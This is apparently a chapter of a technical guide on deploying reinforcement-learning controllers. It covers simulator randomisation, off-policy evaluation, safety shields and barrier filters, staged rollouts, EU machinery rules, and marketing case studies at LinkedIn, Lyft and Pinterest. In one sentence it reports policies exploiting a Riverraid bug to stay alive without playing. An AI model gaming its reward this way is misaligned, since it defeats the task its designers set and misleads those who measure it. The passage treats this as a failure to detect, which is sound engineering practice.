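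**Randomising parameters** helps when engineers can't measure a quantity exactly or when it changes over time. The simulator draws new values for each run, such as a friction between 0.4 and 0.8, and the policy has to do well across the range. Policies trained on fixed values can be fragile. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues changed the length, mass or friction of a simulated machine after training, the policy often failed completely.

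The width of the ranges involves a trade-off, because wider ranges slowed learning in the team's tests and policies trained for the worst case in a range tend to be too cautious. Some variation should also follow a pattern. To imitate wear and repair, the team let a parameter drift upwards over many runs and then reset it. A policy that receives recent readings as well as the current one may be able to identify the current conditions and adapt.

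Randomisation can't supply what the simulator leaves out. If simulated customers never switch off their notifications, varying their response rates won't teach the policy to avoid sending too many. Training also tends to exploit any simulator error that increases the reward, as with the policies that used a bug in Riverraid to stay alive without playing. Engineers can replay the highest-scoring runs to look for impossible behaviour, and test the finished policy in a second simulator built by other people. A much lower score in the second simulator suggests that the policy relied on a quirk of the first.

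### Estimating a new policy's results from old records

A log can also be used for testing. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from data collected under another. The basic method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded decisions that the new policy would make more often:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ w × R, where w = π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

N is the number of recorded decisions, R the reward that followed each, π(a|s) the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, and μ(a|s) the probability that the old policy took it.

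Suppose that the old policy sent 20% of notifications and dropped the rest, while the new one would send 60%. A recorded "send" gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a "drop" gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The log has ten decisions:

| Action | Times | Visits that followed | Weight | Weighted visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Drop | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The old policy averaged 0.3 visits per decision, and the estimate for the new one is 4/10 = 0.4. This estimate depends heavily on the one visit that came from the two "send" decisions. Without that visit, it would have been 0.1.

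The problem gets much worse when decisions affect later ones, because the weight for a sequence is the product of the weights for its decisions. A sequence of ten sends has a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, but the old policy would produce one only about once in ten million sequences. If the probabilities are the same at every step, the variance of the weight in this example is 2ᵀ − 1 for a sequence of T decisions.

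| Decisions in a sequence | Variance of the weight | A million sequences are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 31 | 31,000 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 980 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 |

The last column shows how many sequences recorded under the new policy would give similar precision. A policy that decides every four hours makes 42 decisions in a week, which is far too many for this method unless the new policy closely resembles the old one.

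Some teams therefore correct for one step at a time, weighting each reward only by the decision just before it, so the variance no longer grows with the length of the sequence. The result is biased because the new policy would also change which states come up. Suppose people open 50% of notifications when rested and 10% when tired of them. Under the old policy, 90% of people are rested, but the new policy sends so many notifications that only 40% would be. The one-step method predicts that people would open 46% of the new policy's notifications, but the true figure would be 26%, so the method overrates a policy that tires people out.

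Yuan and colleagues used a compromise that also estimates how often the new policy would reach each state. Its variance grows roughly with the cube of the sequence length, much more slowly than if it doubled at every step. The method needs many records of each state, so the team left out features that the policy can't influence, such as a person's language, and divided each of the others into ten ranges. They evaluated their 128 policies in the simulator, where they could measure the true results. Weighting whole sequences had the least bias and the most variance, one-step weighting had the most bias and the least variance, and the compromise was in between on both.

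A *doubly robust* estimate combines weighting with a learned model. It starts from the model's predicted reward and uses the log only to correct the prediction, adding w × (actual reward − predicted reward). If the model is fairly accurate, the corrections are small and large weights distort the estimate less. Facebook's Horizon ran six estimators automatically, three that worked step by step and three for sequences. Wide disagreement between such estimators is a useful warning that the estimates may be unreliable.

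### What the log has to contain

These weightings are valid only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take in the same situation. The log must also contain the correct probability of each action at the time of the decision. Reconstructing that probability months later is risky because the software or its settings may have changed. According to Rawat, Horizon recorded it along with the state, the action, the other actions available, the measured results, the next state and the time between decisions.

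Many industrial controllers always respond to the same readings in the same way. Their logs can help calibrate a simulator, but they can't support importance sampling, because the controllers had zero probability of taking any other action.

Information missing from the log can also distort the estimate. If operators slow a machine down whenever it sounds wrong, and the log records the speed but not the sound, slow running will seem to cause breakdowns, because the operators chose it when a breakdown was already likely. The log has to include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the result.

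### The price of exploratory data

A team whose existing system never varies its actions has to add variation, which costs money. Rawat's survey recounts what this cost Meta, and Korenkevych and colleagues give the original figures. Meta's team multiplied each bid by a random factor with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a €2.00 bid usually ended up between €1.80 and €2.20. The change was capped at half the bid.

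This noise caused the loss of about 0.5% mentioned earlier. The team considered that close to the largest loss it could accept for two weeks, even on a fraction of traffic. In return, the team recorded about 200,000 week-long campaigns, with 1.2 billion bidding decisions.

The loss looks reasonable next to the eventual gain of about 0.17%. If both percentages measure the same thing, the gain would have made up for the loss within about six weeks of a full launch, even if the noise had affected all traffic. It affected only a small part, so the recovery would have been much faster. A smaller advertiser would have to explore for longer or add more noise to collect as much information.

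Choosing actions less randomly saves money during data collection but makes later estimates less certain. LinkedIn used a simple scheme that follows the existing policy most of the time and otherwise picks an action at random. If there are two actions and the scheme picks at random 10% of the time, the less favoured action has a probability of 0.05. If a new policy would always take that action, each record of it gets a weight of 20 in the estimate. If the scheme picks at random only 1% of the time, the weight is 200.

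Some actions on a physical machine are too dangerous to try even once. Developers have to learn the effects of these actions from a simulator or from engineering knowledge, and no amount of weighting can remove that need.

### What a reviewer should see before a live test

Whoever approves a live test needs more than one combined score. Suppose that the notification company allows three complaints a day per 1,000 users, and off-policy evaluation gives these invented results:

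| Per 1,000 users a day | Existing controller | New policy, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 400 | 408 (402 to 414) |
| Complaints, all users | 2.5 | 2.8 (2.3 to 3.3) |
| Complaints, new users | 2.7 | 4.5 (2.0 to 7.0) |

A weighted score would probably favour the new policy. The separate figures show that it may break the limit overall and is more likely than not to break it for new users. The reviewer could ask for more data, or for a policy trained with a tighter limit. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2019) similarly recommend reporting each part of the reward separately, counting violations of each limit, and checking the worst-served user as well as the average. They add that owners usually demand a minimum level of performance before allowing a new policy onto a system. It makes sense to set that level before anyone sees the results.

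If a few heavily weighted records supply most of an estimate, its calculated interval may be much too narrow. The team should therefore report the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision. It should also report how many policies it compared. The best of 128 estimates is probably the best partly by luck, so the team should evaluate the selected policy again on data not used to choose it.

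Logs usually contain very few safety violations, because the old controller avoided them. Even zero violations in 1,000 independent runs is consistent with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000. The team therefore has to simulate unusual customers and rare machine conditions, such as a stuck sensor during a delay on a worn machine, and report those results separately. Meta's value estimates were generally accurate in simulation, but some were too high, particularly for campaigns with small budgets.

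A learned policy should be compared with a properly tuned version of the existing controller. Rawat's simulation of a supply chain shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Once it had learned, a policy based on a neural model cost 8.00 per period, against 9.84 for a sensible hand-built rule, 106 for a naive method and 6.61 for the best possible policy. It therefore saved about 2 per period over the hand-built rule, but nearly 100 over the naive method. Over all 500 periods, including the time spent learning, the hand-built rule was cheaper, with a total cost about 1,965 above the best possible, against 3,879 for the learned policy.

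## Launching in stages and enforcing limits on the running system

Logs and simulators don't capture everything a policy will meet in service, so one that passed every earlier test can still choose a harmful action. Teams therefore enforce limits that hold regardless of the network's output. These range from a single line of code to methods that need an accurate model of the machine and must find a safe action within milliseconds.

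### Ranges, masks and rate limits

A *narrow action range* limits the system to actions within fixed bounds. For example, an oven's software might accept only settings between 180 and 220 degrees. This requires someone who knows the right bounds, but no model or sensor.

*HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes such limits in an advertising system built by engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Every two minutes, a learned policy chooses which of several bidding programs to use. Whichever program it chooses, the software keeps each bid within a range around the advertiser's target cost per customer, and that range can never extend below 0.1 times or above 3 times the target.

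The range restricts one bid at a time, while the advertisers' budget and cost limits apply to totals, yet the paper claims that the range guarantees those limits. In the live test, 93.2% of spending went to campaigns that met their target cost, and the rest went to campaigns that missed it.

An *action mask* removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, and the set of forbidden actions can change with the situation. A mask that blocks notifications after ten at night needs only a clock. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a more complex mask for a simulated grid with slippery floors and lava. Its software builds a model of the grid, calculates the risk of every action in every state, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

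In that case the model comes from the game itself, so it is accurate. The mask would permit dangerous steps on a real floor that is slipperier than the model assumes. A wrong position reading has a similar effect, because the software then applies the mask for a different place. The team also has to decide what happens when the mask blocks every action.

A *rate limit* restricts how far an action can move from the previous one, typically to within 20% in the Kuaishou system. Enforcing it requires only the last action. It prevents sudden jumps but not steady drift, because four consecutive rises of 20% more than double a bid.

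A rate limit can also delay a necessary correction. Kuaishou's formula applies the range first and the rate limit last. If the last bid was €2.00 and the upper bound falls to €1.00, the rate limit forces the next three bids to be €1.60, €1.28 and €1.02. All three exceed the new bound, although the paper states that every bid respects both limits. The same ordering on a machine could slow an emergency stop, so stop commands should bypass the rate limit.

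### Fallback controllers and shields

A *fallback controller* is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one leaves its permitted range. Wu and colleagues switch campaigns with fewer than three sales a day to a more conservative bidding program, because these campaigns produce too little data to support the learned choice. In their system, a language model sets the bounds every hour. If its output is still invalid after three retries, the software keeps the last valid settings.

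A fallback controller relies on an alarm to trigger it in time. It fails if the system can no longer be recovered, as when a cart is moving too fast to stop, or if both controllers read the same broken sensor. A PID controller can also start badly because its integral term may have kept growing while the policy was in control. Engineers should test the handover from bad starting conditions.

A *shield* checks each action the policy proposes, replaces it if it is unsafe, and then lets the policy continue. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) explains that a shield can work with any learning algorithm because it sits outside the training rule. In that paper, the region the shield treats as safe can grow as data arrive. The method uses one set of data to propose a larger region and another to certify it, and keeps the old shield if certification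 fails.

Most shields predict an action's outcome, so their reliability depends on how accurate the prediction is. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) compared a filter that evaluates actions directly with one that relies on a separate model. The direct filter was safer, probably because errors in the model add to errors in the filter.

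A policy that trains behind a shield may also come to depend on it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents this as an advantage, because the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning to avoid danger. But such training does little to teach the policy to avoid hazards by itself, and it could head straight for one if the shield's sensor fails. A team can check for this dependence by running the policy in a simulator with the shield off, and by logging how often the shield changes an action when it is on. Including the limit in training, as in the constrained methods described earlier, also helps. In the 2025 comparison, a policy trained with the filter's condition had a 100% safety rate and a lower cost than policies trained with another algorithm and then corrected by the filter.

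### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function*, h, assigns a number to every state. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. A filter based on it permits an action only if:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Here dh/dt is how fast h changes under that action, and α sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it must not fall. The filter usually picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

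Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, points out that the guarantee depends on a further condition, which many papers assume without checking. In every state of the region claimed to be safe, at least one action that the machine can really carry out must pass the test:

max over available actions of dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Suppose a warehouse cart must not cross a line on the floor. If h is its distance from the line and it drives straight at the line, dh/dt is minus its speed. With α at 1 per second, the condition limits the cart's speed in m/s to at most h in metres. If the policy outputs 1.5 m/s at a distance of 1 m, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s. The table compares this rule with what the cart can do if its brakes slow it by 1 m/s each second.

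| Distance to the line | Speed the barrier allows | Fastest speed from which the cart can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 4.0 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

At 4 m, the filter would allow a speed of 4 m/s, and the cart would then cross the line at 2.8 m/s with its brakes fully on, because the rule assumes that the cart can change speed instantly. One of Kim's remedies is to restrict the speeds for which the team claims safety. With a cap of 1 m/s, the rule first slows the cart 1 m from the line and never requires more braking than the cart can deliver. A smaller α also makes the condition easier to meet, but it makes the cart slow down farther from the line than necessary.

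Kim argues that many demonstrations avoid this problem by using robots that are safe whenever they stand still, such as an arm whose motors follow speed commands closely. Simple geometric limits would also prevent collisions for these robots, so success with them is weak evidence that a method would keep a machine with momentum safe.

Keeping a safe distance is harder when people move, even for a robot that can stop instantly. If someone walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s and it can back away at only 1 m/s, no action preserves the distance. If the camera misses the person, h stays large and the filter lets every action through. A cautious team subtracts the sensor's worst error from each measured distance and treats a missing reading as an obstacle.

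### Filter tests in 2025 and 2026

Filters can remove violations with little or no loss in performance when their predictions are accurate. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, with three training runs per method. Without the filter, the policy broke the safety limit on 23% of steps and had an average score of 88.5. With the filter, there were no violations and the average score was 88.6. A policy trained with a penalty for violations, but no filter, still broke the limit on 22% of steps and scored only 54.4. Across all the simulated tasks, the paper identifies prediction error as the main factor in how well the filter worked.

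In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a deliberately weak driving policy hit the road's edges between 7 and 28.6 times per run, depending on the traffic scenario, but never hit them with a barrier filter. However, the edges don't move, and their positions were known.

Results were much worse with moving hazards in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), which tested a shield on a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The shield reduced the share of episodes with a collision, as the study defines it, from 65.6% to 27.3%, while task completion fell only slightly, from 62.9% to 61.4%. The share of episodes with recorded contact between robot and hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%, which would still be far too high near people.

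Neither the driving result nor this one should count as evidence from real machines. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports trials on a real robot, including one in which it fed a person, but the policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. They succeeded about 80% of the time both with and without a filter that slows the robot along its planned path when a person is near. A barrier filter instead pushes the robot off the path, often into situations the policy had not learned to handle. In simulation, the slowing filter had a 51% higher success rate than the barrier filter.

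*Shield-Loco* (2026) tested a filter for walking policies on a four-legged Unitree Go2, in a simulator and on the real robot. The paper counts violations in the planned footsteps separately from physical contact with obstacles, because a robot can hit something while following a plan that looks safe. The search for safe footsteps is slow, so the walking policy keeps running 50 times a second without waiting for it. If the search is late, the robot has an outdated plan but doesn't fall because of it.

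Violation rates for reinforcement-learning policies on real hardware are still hard to find. A team that relies on a filter will have to measure them on its own machine, and a staged launch lets it do so with limited harm.

### From shadow mode to full control

A cautious launch has four stages:

1. **Shadow mode.** The policy receives live data and computes actions, but the old controller stays in charge. The team learns whether the policy is fast enough, how it handles missing readings, and how often the filter would have stepped in.
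2. **Advice.** An operator sees each proposed action and accepts or rejects it. The software should log the reason for each rejection.
3. **A small share.** The policy controls a few randomly chosen campaigns, or one machine on one shift, with the old controller ready to take over.
4. **Widening.** The share grows in steps, each with a minimum duration and results that the team has to see before going on.

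Shadow mode can't show what the policy's own actions would lead to, because the old controller keeps the system in familiar conditions. Having operators approve the policy's advice suits a furnace that changes over minutes, although they may start approving everything out of habit. Nobody could respond in time to advice on advertising bids or a robot's balance, so for these the small-share stage has to come straight after shadow mode.

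Wu and colleagues document the last two stages for the Kuaishou system in December 2025, on what they call a major advertising platform. ROI is the value of sales divided by the money spent.

| Dates | Share of advertisements | Campaigns | Total budget | Reported gain in ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 December | 5% | 1,247 | $2.1 million | 3.0% |
| 8–14 December | 20% | 4,982 | $8.7 million | 3.3% |
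| 15–28 December | 100% | All | Not given | 3.5% |

The first two gains come from comparisons with campaigns still on the old system. The last is harder to interpret because every advertisement was on the new system, leaving no simultaneous comparison, and the weeks around Christmas are unusual for advertising. Keeping even 2% of campaigns on the old system would have solved this. A week per stage is also too short to reveal slow effects, which need monitoring long after launch. The account of the rollout includes no criterion for halting it.

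### Stopping rules

Before launch, a team should write down the conditions under which it will stop the policy. After launch, people who have worked on a system for a year can easily find reasons to discount a bad week. The rules below are made-up examples for a mobile warehouse robot.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Contact with a person, or a limit broken despite the filter | Stop the robot, restart only after a review |
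| No reading from a safety sensor for 0.2 seconds | Brake to a standstill |
| The filter finds no safe action | Hand over to the fallback, review the same day |
| The filter changes actions twice as often as in shadow mode | Return to the previous stage |

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters* measures three rates that suit such rules: how often the system is outside its safe region, how often the filter changes an action, and how often the filter relaxes its condition because no action meets it. The last rate can give warning before anything goes wrong.

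More common and less serious events need a threshold that allows for chance. Suppose the notification company tests its new policy on 10,000 users and allows 3 complaints a day per 1,000 users, or 30 a day in total. The old controller averages 25. If the new policy also averages 25, it will exceed 30 by chance on about one day in seven, so a rule based on single days would stop good policies. A weekly limit of 210 would stop such a policy in fewer than one week in a hundred, and would almost always catch one that causes 3.5 complaints a day per 1,000 users. These estimates hold only if complaints are independent, but one badly worded message can annoy thousands of people at once, so the team should check how much weekly totals have varied in the past. It could also add a higher daily limit, say 45, to catch sudden failures.

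### What the law asks of learned controllers in machinery

Some of these protections are becoming legal requirements for machines sold in Europe. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. A correction changed the date from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

Annex III of the Regulation sets safety requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and they must allow the machine to be corrected at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year.

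Under more general rules in the same annex, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A shield that enlarges its own safe region would be hard to reconcile with these rules unless the manufacturer had assessed the enlargement in advance. The rules may also require autonomous vehicles and other mobile machines to have a remote control that lets a supervisor only start them, stop them or move them to a safe position. Where this control is required, the machine must not run without it.

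According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, the Regulation also requires an outside assessment of safety components that use self-evolving machine learning, and of machinery with such systems built in. This appears to favour designs in which a conventional filter provides the safety function and the learned policy only proposes actions. It is less clear whether a frozen policy counts as self-evolving. Cristal Standards (2025), a trade publication, notes that the Regulation has no explicit technical definition of the term.

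In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's product list where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI now performs safety functions once handled by mechanical guards or people, and that a failure can kill. But the Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and sets the same date, 2 August 2028, for the Act's high-risk rules on other products. Workers therefore lose protection only if the Commission's requirements arrive late or are weaker.

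The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety function to one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A policy that only improves a machine's speed does not serve that purpose, but it could still count as a safety component because that term also covers parts whose failure endangers health, safety or property.

The International Organization for Standardization revised its safety standard for industrial robots in 2025 (*Robotics — Safety requirements*, ISO 10218-1:2025). The new edition divides robots into two classes, adds a test of the maximum force that Class I robots can exert, and covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. Its list of main changes does not mention machine learning. The standard covers functions such as monitoring speed, limiting stopping distance, and keeping a robot's speed and distance from people within bounds. A robot can have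 these functions whether a person or a neural network wrote its controller.

The 2025 edition avoids the term "collaborative robot". A company can validate only a particular application as collaborative, because the same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a blade. The companion standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, covers the installed robot and its surroundings. Part 1 applies to industrial workplaces and excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach.

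## Marketing: notifications, coupons, advertising bids and recommendations

A badly timed notification does far less harm than a badly timed robot movement, and a large platform makes millions of notification decisions a day. Companies can therefore test a marketing policy on real users much sooner than a plant can test a control policy on its only furnace, and several have published their results. Most of these systems must balance something the company wants more of, such as visits or clicks, against something it has to limit, such as messages or spending.

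### LinkedIn's notifications

Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe how LinkedIn decided which notifications to send. Some were urgent, such as news of a live video. Others could wait, such as a colleague's work anniversary, and went into a queue for each user. Every few hours, LinkedIn's system decided whether to send the best one in the queue.

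The policy has two actions, send and not send. If it chooses not to send, the system drops an urgent notification but may put a queued one back. The state includes the number on the app's badge, the time of the user's last visit, how many notifications the user received in the past week, and profile information. The reward for each decision is:

reward = w₁ × visits before the next decision + w₂ × predicted chance of a click − w₃ × notifications sent (1 or 0)

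The click term is zero if no notification is sent. Visits count whether or not the notification caused them, so a single reward is weak evidence of the effect of sending, and training has to compare many decisions to estimate it. The team used an existing model's click prediction instead of the actual click, which adds some bias but removes a lot of random variation. Candidate notifications arrive at irregular times, so later rewards are discounted by elapsed time, not by the number of decisions.

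The weights determine when a notification is worth sending. LinkedIn doesn't publish its weights, but suppose that a visit is worth 1, a click is worth 0.2, and each notification sent subtracts 0.05. A 10% chance of a click adds 0.02, so the notification is worth sending only if it also brings at least 0.03 extra visits on average, after subtracting any later visits it prevents. LinkedIn's team based its first weights on past experiments and on analyses of how each measure related to the company's long-term goals. It then trained policies with different weights, estimated their results from logs, and tested the best ones live.

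LinkedIn describes notification volume as a *guardrail*, a secondary measure that a change to a live system must not push past a stated level. However, the reward only includes a penalty for volume and sets no limit on it, so training can still produce a policy that sends more notifications if the reward from extra visits outweighs the penalty.

The training data covered one week and a small percentage of users, for whom the system sometimes decided at random whether to send a notification. The team trained one policy with ordinary deep Q-learning and another with the conservative penalty described earlier. LinkedIn's existing system was a strong baseline. It predicted how sending a notification would affect visits and clicks, and sent it if a weighted sum of those predictions passed a threshold that LinkedIn had tuned in live experiments. The table shows the live results against that system.

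| Measure | Ordinary Q-learning | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | No significant change | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Notifications sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click rate | −7.79% | +2.26% |

Combining the last two rows gives a rough figure for total clicks. The ordinary policy sent nearly 8% more notifications but got about 0.7% fewer clicks, while the conservative policy sent fewer notifications and got about 0.5% more clicks. The visit figures cover the whole site, including people who came without a notification, so the effect on visits that notifications can influence must be larger than 0.24%.

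The gains estimated from logs had been much larger. Most of the conservative policies seemed to raise the main measures by over 10%, though they also sent 5% to 25% more notifications, unlike the policy in the live test. Prabhakar and colleagues knew that their estimates tended to be too high and used them mainly to rank candidate policies. Across six policies, the estimates correlated closely with live results for notification volume (a squared correlation of 0.94) and less closely for weekly active users (0.68).

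In a further live test, the team replaced observed visits in the reward with predicted visits, which are less noisy. Visits rose by another 0.35% and notifications fell by 1.44%. This change improved results at least as much as the earlier switch from supervised to reinforcement learning.

LinkedIn gave the conservative policy to all users. The account dates from 2022, so it doesn't show whether the system is still in full use. It also doesn't state how long the tests ran. It lists turning off notifications as a possible user response but reports no results for it. That response is probably the clearest sign that a policy sends too many notifications.

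### Coupons and the budget behind them

With no budget, a company could judge each customer separately and offer a coupon whenever the expected extra profit exceeded the cost. With a fixed budget, a coupon for one customer uses money that another could have had, so the right offer for each person depends on everyone else. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SACO*, write the problem as:

maximise Σ r·x subject to Σ c·x ≤ B

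The sums cover every customer, round and type of coupon. The decision x is 1 if the customer gets that coupon and 0 if not, r is the revenue that follows, c is the cost, and B is the budget. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the company can again decide for each customer separately, by choosing the coupon with the highest r − λc. Suppose a €5 coupon would bring €20 of extra revenue from one customer, €12 from a second and €8 from a third, and the budget is €10. With any λ between 1.6 and 2.4, the company gives coupons to the first two customers and spends exactly its budget.

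Finding the right λ on live customers is risky, because primal-dual training may overspend until λ is high enough, and a company can't take back coupons that customers already hold. If an early policy uses 80% of the month's budget in the first week, later policies have only 20% left. Coupon teams therefore learn from logs. The three studies below include no live tests, and all their results are estimates from logs or simulations.

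Xiao, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing*, a study first presented in 2019, worked on cash coupons that the payment service Alipay sent to users over several days. The aim was to keep people active the next day. They prove that spending never rises when λ does. Let policy A be the best at a high price λ₁ and policy B the best at a lower price λ₂. A scores at least as well as B at λ₁, and B at least as well as A at λ₂. Adding these two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves:

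(λ₁ − λ₂) × (cost of A − cost of B) ≤ 0

Since λ₁ is the higher price, A can't cost more than B. The team can therefore find the right price by repeatedly halving the range. It tries the middle price, then keeps the upper half if spending is over budget and the lower half if it is under. Ten rounds narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. However, spending can jump across the budget at a single price, as complaints did in the earlier notification example, and then no price makes spending match the budget exactly.

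The team trained one model of how customers respond and what they cost, then chose coupons by searching a few steps ahead in the model. They could then handle a new price by running the search again, without training a new policy for every price, which would take too long.

The paper's text reports a 13.61% gain over random offers, but its results table shows a reward of 0.693 against 0.687 for random offers on the same budget, a gain of only 0.87%. The method could also match the reward of random offers at 9.4% lower cost. A constrained bandit, which ignores later effects, saved 5.5%, so planning ahead saved roughly another 4%.

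Kong and colleagues train a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict which coupon the old system gave, based on the customer's history, the remaining revenue target, the money still to be spent and the price λ. The method is closer to selective imitation than to trial and error. In simulators built from four datasets, one from TikTok's owner ByteDance, it earned 3.60% more revenue on average than rival methods.

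That figure needs some care. In two of the datasets, "cost" means a visit or a click and "revenue" means a conversion, rather than money. The comparison with the method of Xiao and colleagues uses three fixed prices and omits the price search that was their main contribution. Kong and colleagues also pick λ at random for each logged customer, so it carries no information about which coupon the customer received. It's hard to see how the network could learn from it to spend less at a higher price. The network may instead be limiting its spending based on another input, the money still to be spent.

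Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Next Best Action*, studied ride coupons at Lyft. They sorted riders into eight groups by rating each rider high or low on recency of last ride, ride frequency and spending. Each week, a rider either gets a coupon or doesn't. This gives only 16 combinations of group and action, so a standard method called linear programming finds the best policy for the estimated model without a neural network.

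The solution also gives the Lagrange multiplier for each limit, here called its *shadow price*. If the budget's shadow price is 1.4, the next dollar of coupons brings $1.40 of long-term value. If a rule guarantees new riders a minimum share of coupons, its shadow price shows what the guarantee costs in long-term value.

Lyft's past policy had given relatively more coupons to its most frequent riders. The new policy moved some of those coupons to recent customers and to high-spending riders who had stopped riding. A policy that maximised only the current week's reward gave more coupons to dormant riders because they had the strongest immediate response, while the long-term policy gave more to new riders, who might form a habit.

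The team trained the policy on 52 weeks of data and evaluated it on a model built from the next 16. They estimated that customer value would be 19% higher than under the past policy and 8% higher than under the short-sighted one. But the policy and the evaluation use the same eight groups, so if riders within a group respond differently because of their earlier history, both will be wrong in the same way and the later data won't reveal the error. The discount factor of 0.9 per week also gives "lifetime" value a horizon of only about ten weeks. LinkedIn's experience with estimates from logs suggests that the gain in a live test would be much smaller.

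### Advertising bids

On most large platforms, advertisers set a budget and a target, and the platform bids for them each time it has space to show an ad. Let x be 1 if the ad wins a given space and 0 if not, c the price of the space, and p the chance of a click. With a budget of B and a target cost per click of C, the problem is:

maximise Σ p·x

subject to Σ c·x ≤ B and Σ c·x ≤ C × Σ p·x

The last condition is the same as total cost divided by expected clicks being at most C. Written as sums, each limit can have its own Lagrange multiplier, λ for the budget and μ for the cost per click. A space is then worth buying if p − λc − μ(c − Cp) is positive, which means:

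c < p × (1 + μC) / (λ + μ)

The fraction is the same for every ad space. In an auction where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, the best bid is therefore the chance of a click times one number, which the bidding system must adjust as traffic and competition change. A single click can cost more than C because the limit applies to the average cost per click.

Zhou, Loh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest*, kept the PID controller that already adjusted bids at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. Once a day, for each campaign, a learned policy sets how strongly the controller responds to the current gap from its target and to the accumulated gap. Each of these two settings can go down by a fixed percentage, stay the same or go up, giving nine possible actions. The controller still adjusts bids every few seconds, so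 a bad choice by the policy can do only limited damage.

Cost per click is an objective in this system, not a limit. The network predicts how each action would change the share of the budget spent and the cost per click, both as percentages of the results with the default settings. The team chose percentages because a difference between $1.01 and $1.00 is hard to learn when other campaigns pay $50. The two predictions combine only when the policy has to act:

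score = change in budget spent − β(d) × change in cost per click

Here d is the number of days left in the campaign. Unspent money rolls over to the next day, so the weight β on cost starts high and shrinks as the end approaches. The team can change β without retraining.

The discount factor is zero, so this is a bandit, and only the hand-chosen schedule for β accounts for later days. That may suit the problem well, but Pinterest's results therefore aren't evidence that learning long-term effects works. The seven-day live test produced these changes relative to the default settings.

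| Measure | All campaigns | Campaigns that ended during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About unchanged | +0.43% |
| Clicks | +0.19% | +0.25% |
| Cost per click | −0.25% | +0.18% |

The 0.25% fall in cost is statistically significant. For an advertiser who pays €1.00 per click and spends €10,000, it means 25 extra clicks. But the cost per click was slightly higher for campaigns that ended during the test. This is roughly as expected, because the policy gives less weight to cost near the end of a campaign. A week is too short to show whether the policy lowers the cost per click over the whole of a long campaign.

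After the launch, Zhou and colleagues kept a small share of traffic on the default settings for two months. Cost per click was 0.98% lower under the new system for campaigns with at least seven days left, and 0.72% lower for those with less time left. The groups were too unequal in size for a statistical test, so the team treats these figures as showing only the direction of the effect.

The policy was not compared with a hand-written rule that changes the settings at the same points in a campaign. The default settings were the same for every campaign, while the policy's priorities depend heavily on the days remaining, so such a rule might capture part of the gain with almost no extra work.

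The reported gain from the Kuaishou bidding system described earlier was much larger, at about 3% in sales per dollar, though sales per dollar and cost per click are different measures and can't be ranked directly. The system switches between whole bidding programs, so it can improve or worsen results more than small daily adjustments can.

Comparing campaigns also creates a problem specific to auctions. If the new system wins cheap ad spaces that campaigns on the old system would otherwise have bought, the old campaigns' costs rise. The measured benefit is then too large, and part of it disappears once every campaign has the new system. Dividing users into groups and giving each campaign a separate budget for each group largely avoids this. Pinterest does so when it collects random training data.

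### Videos and playlists

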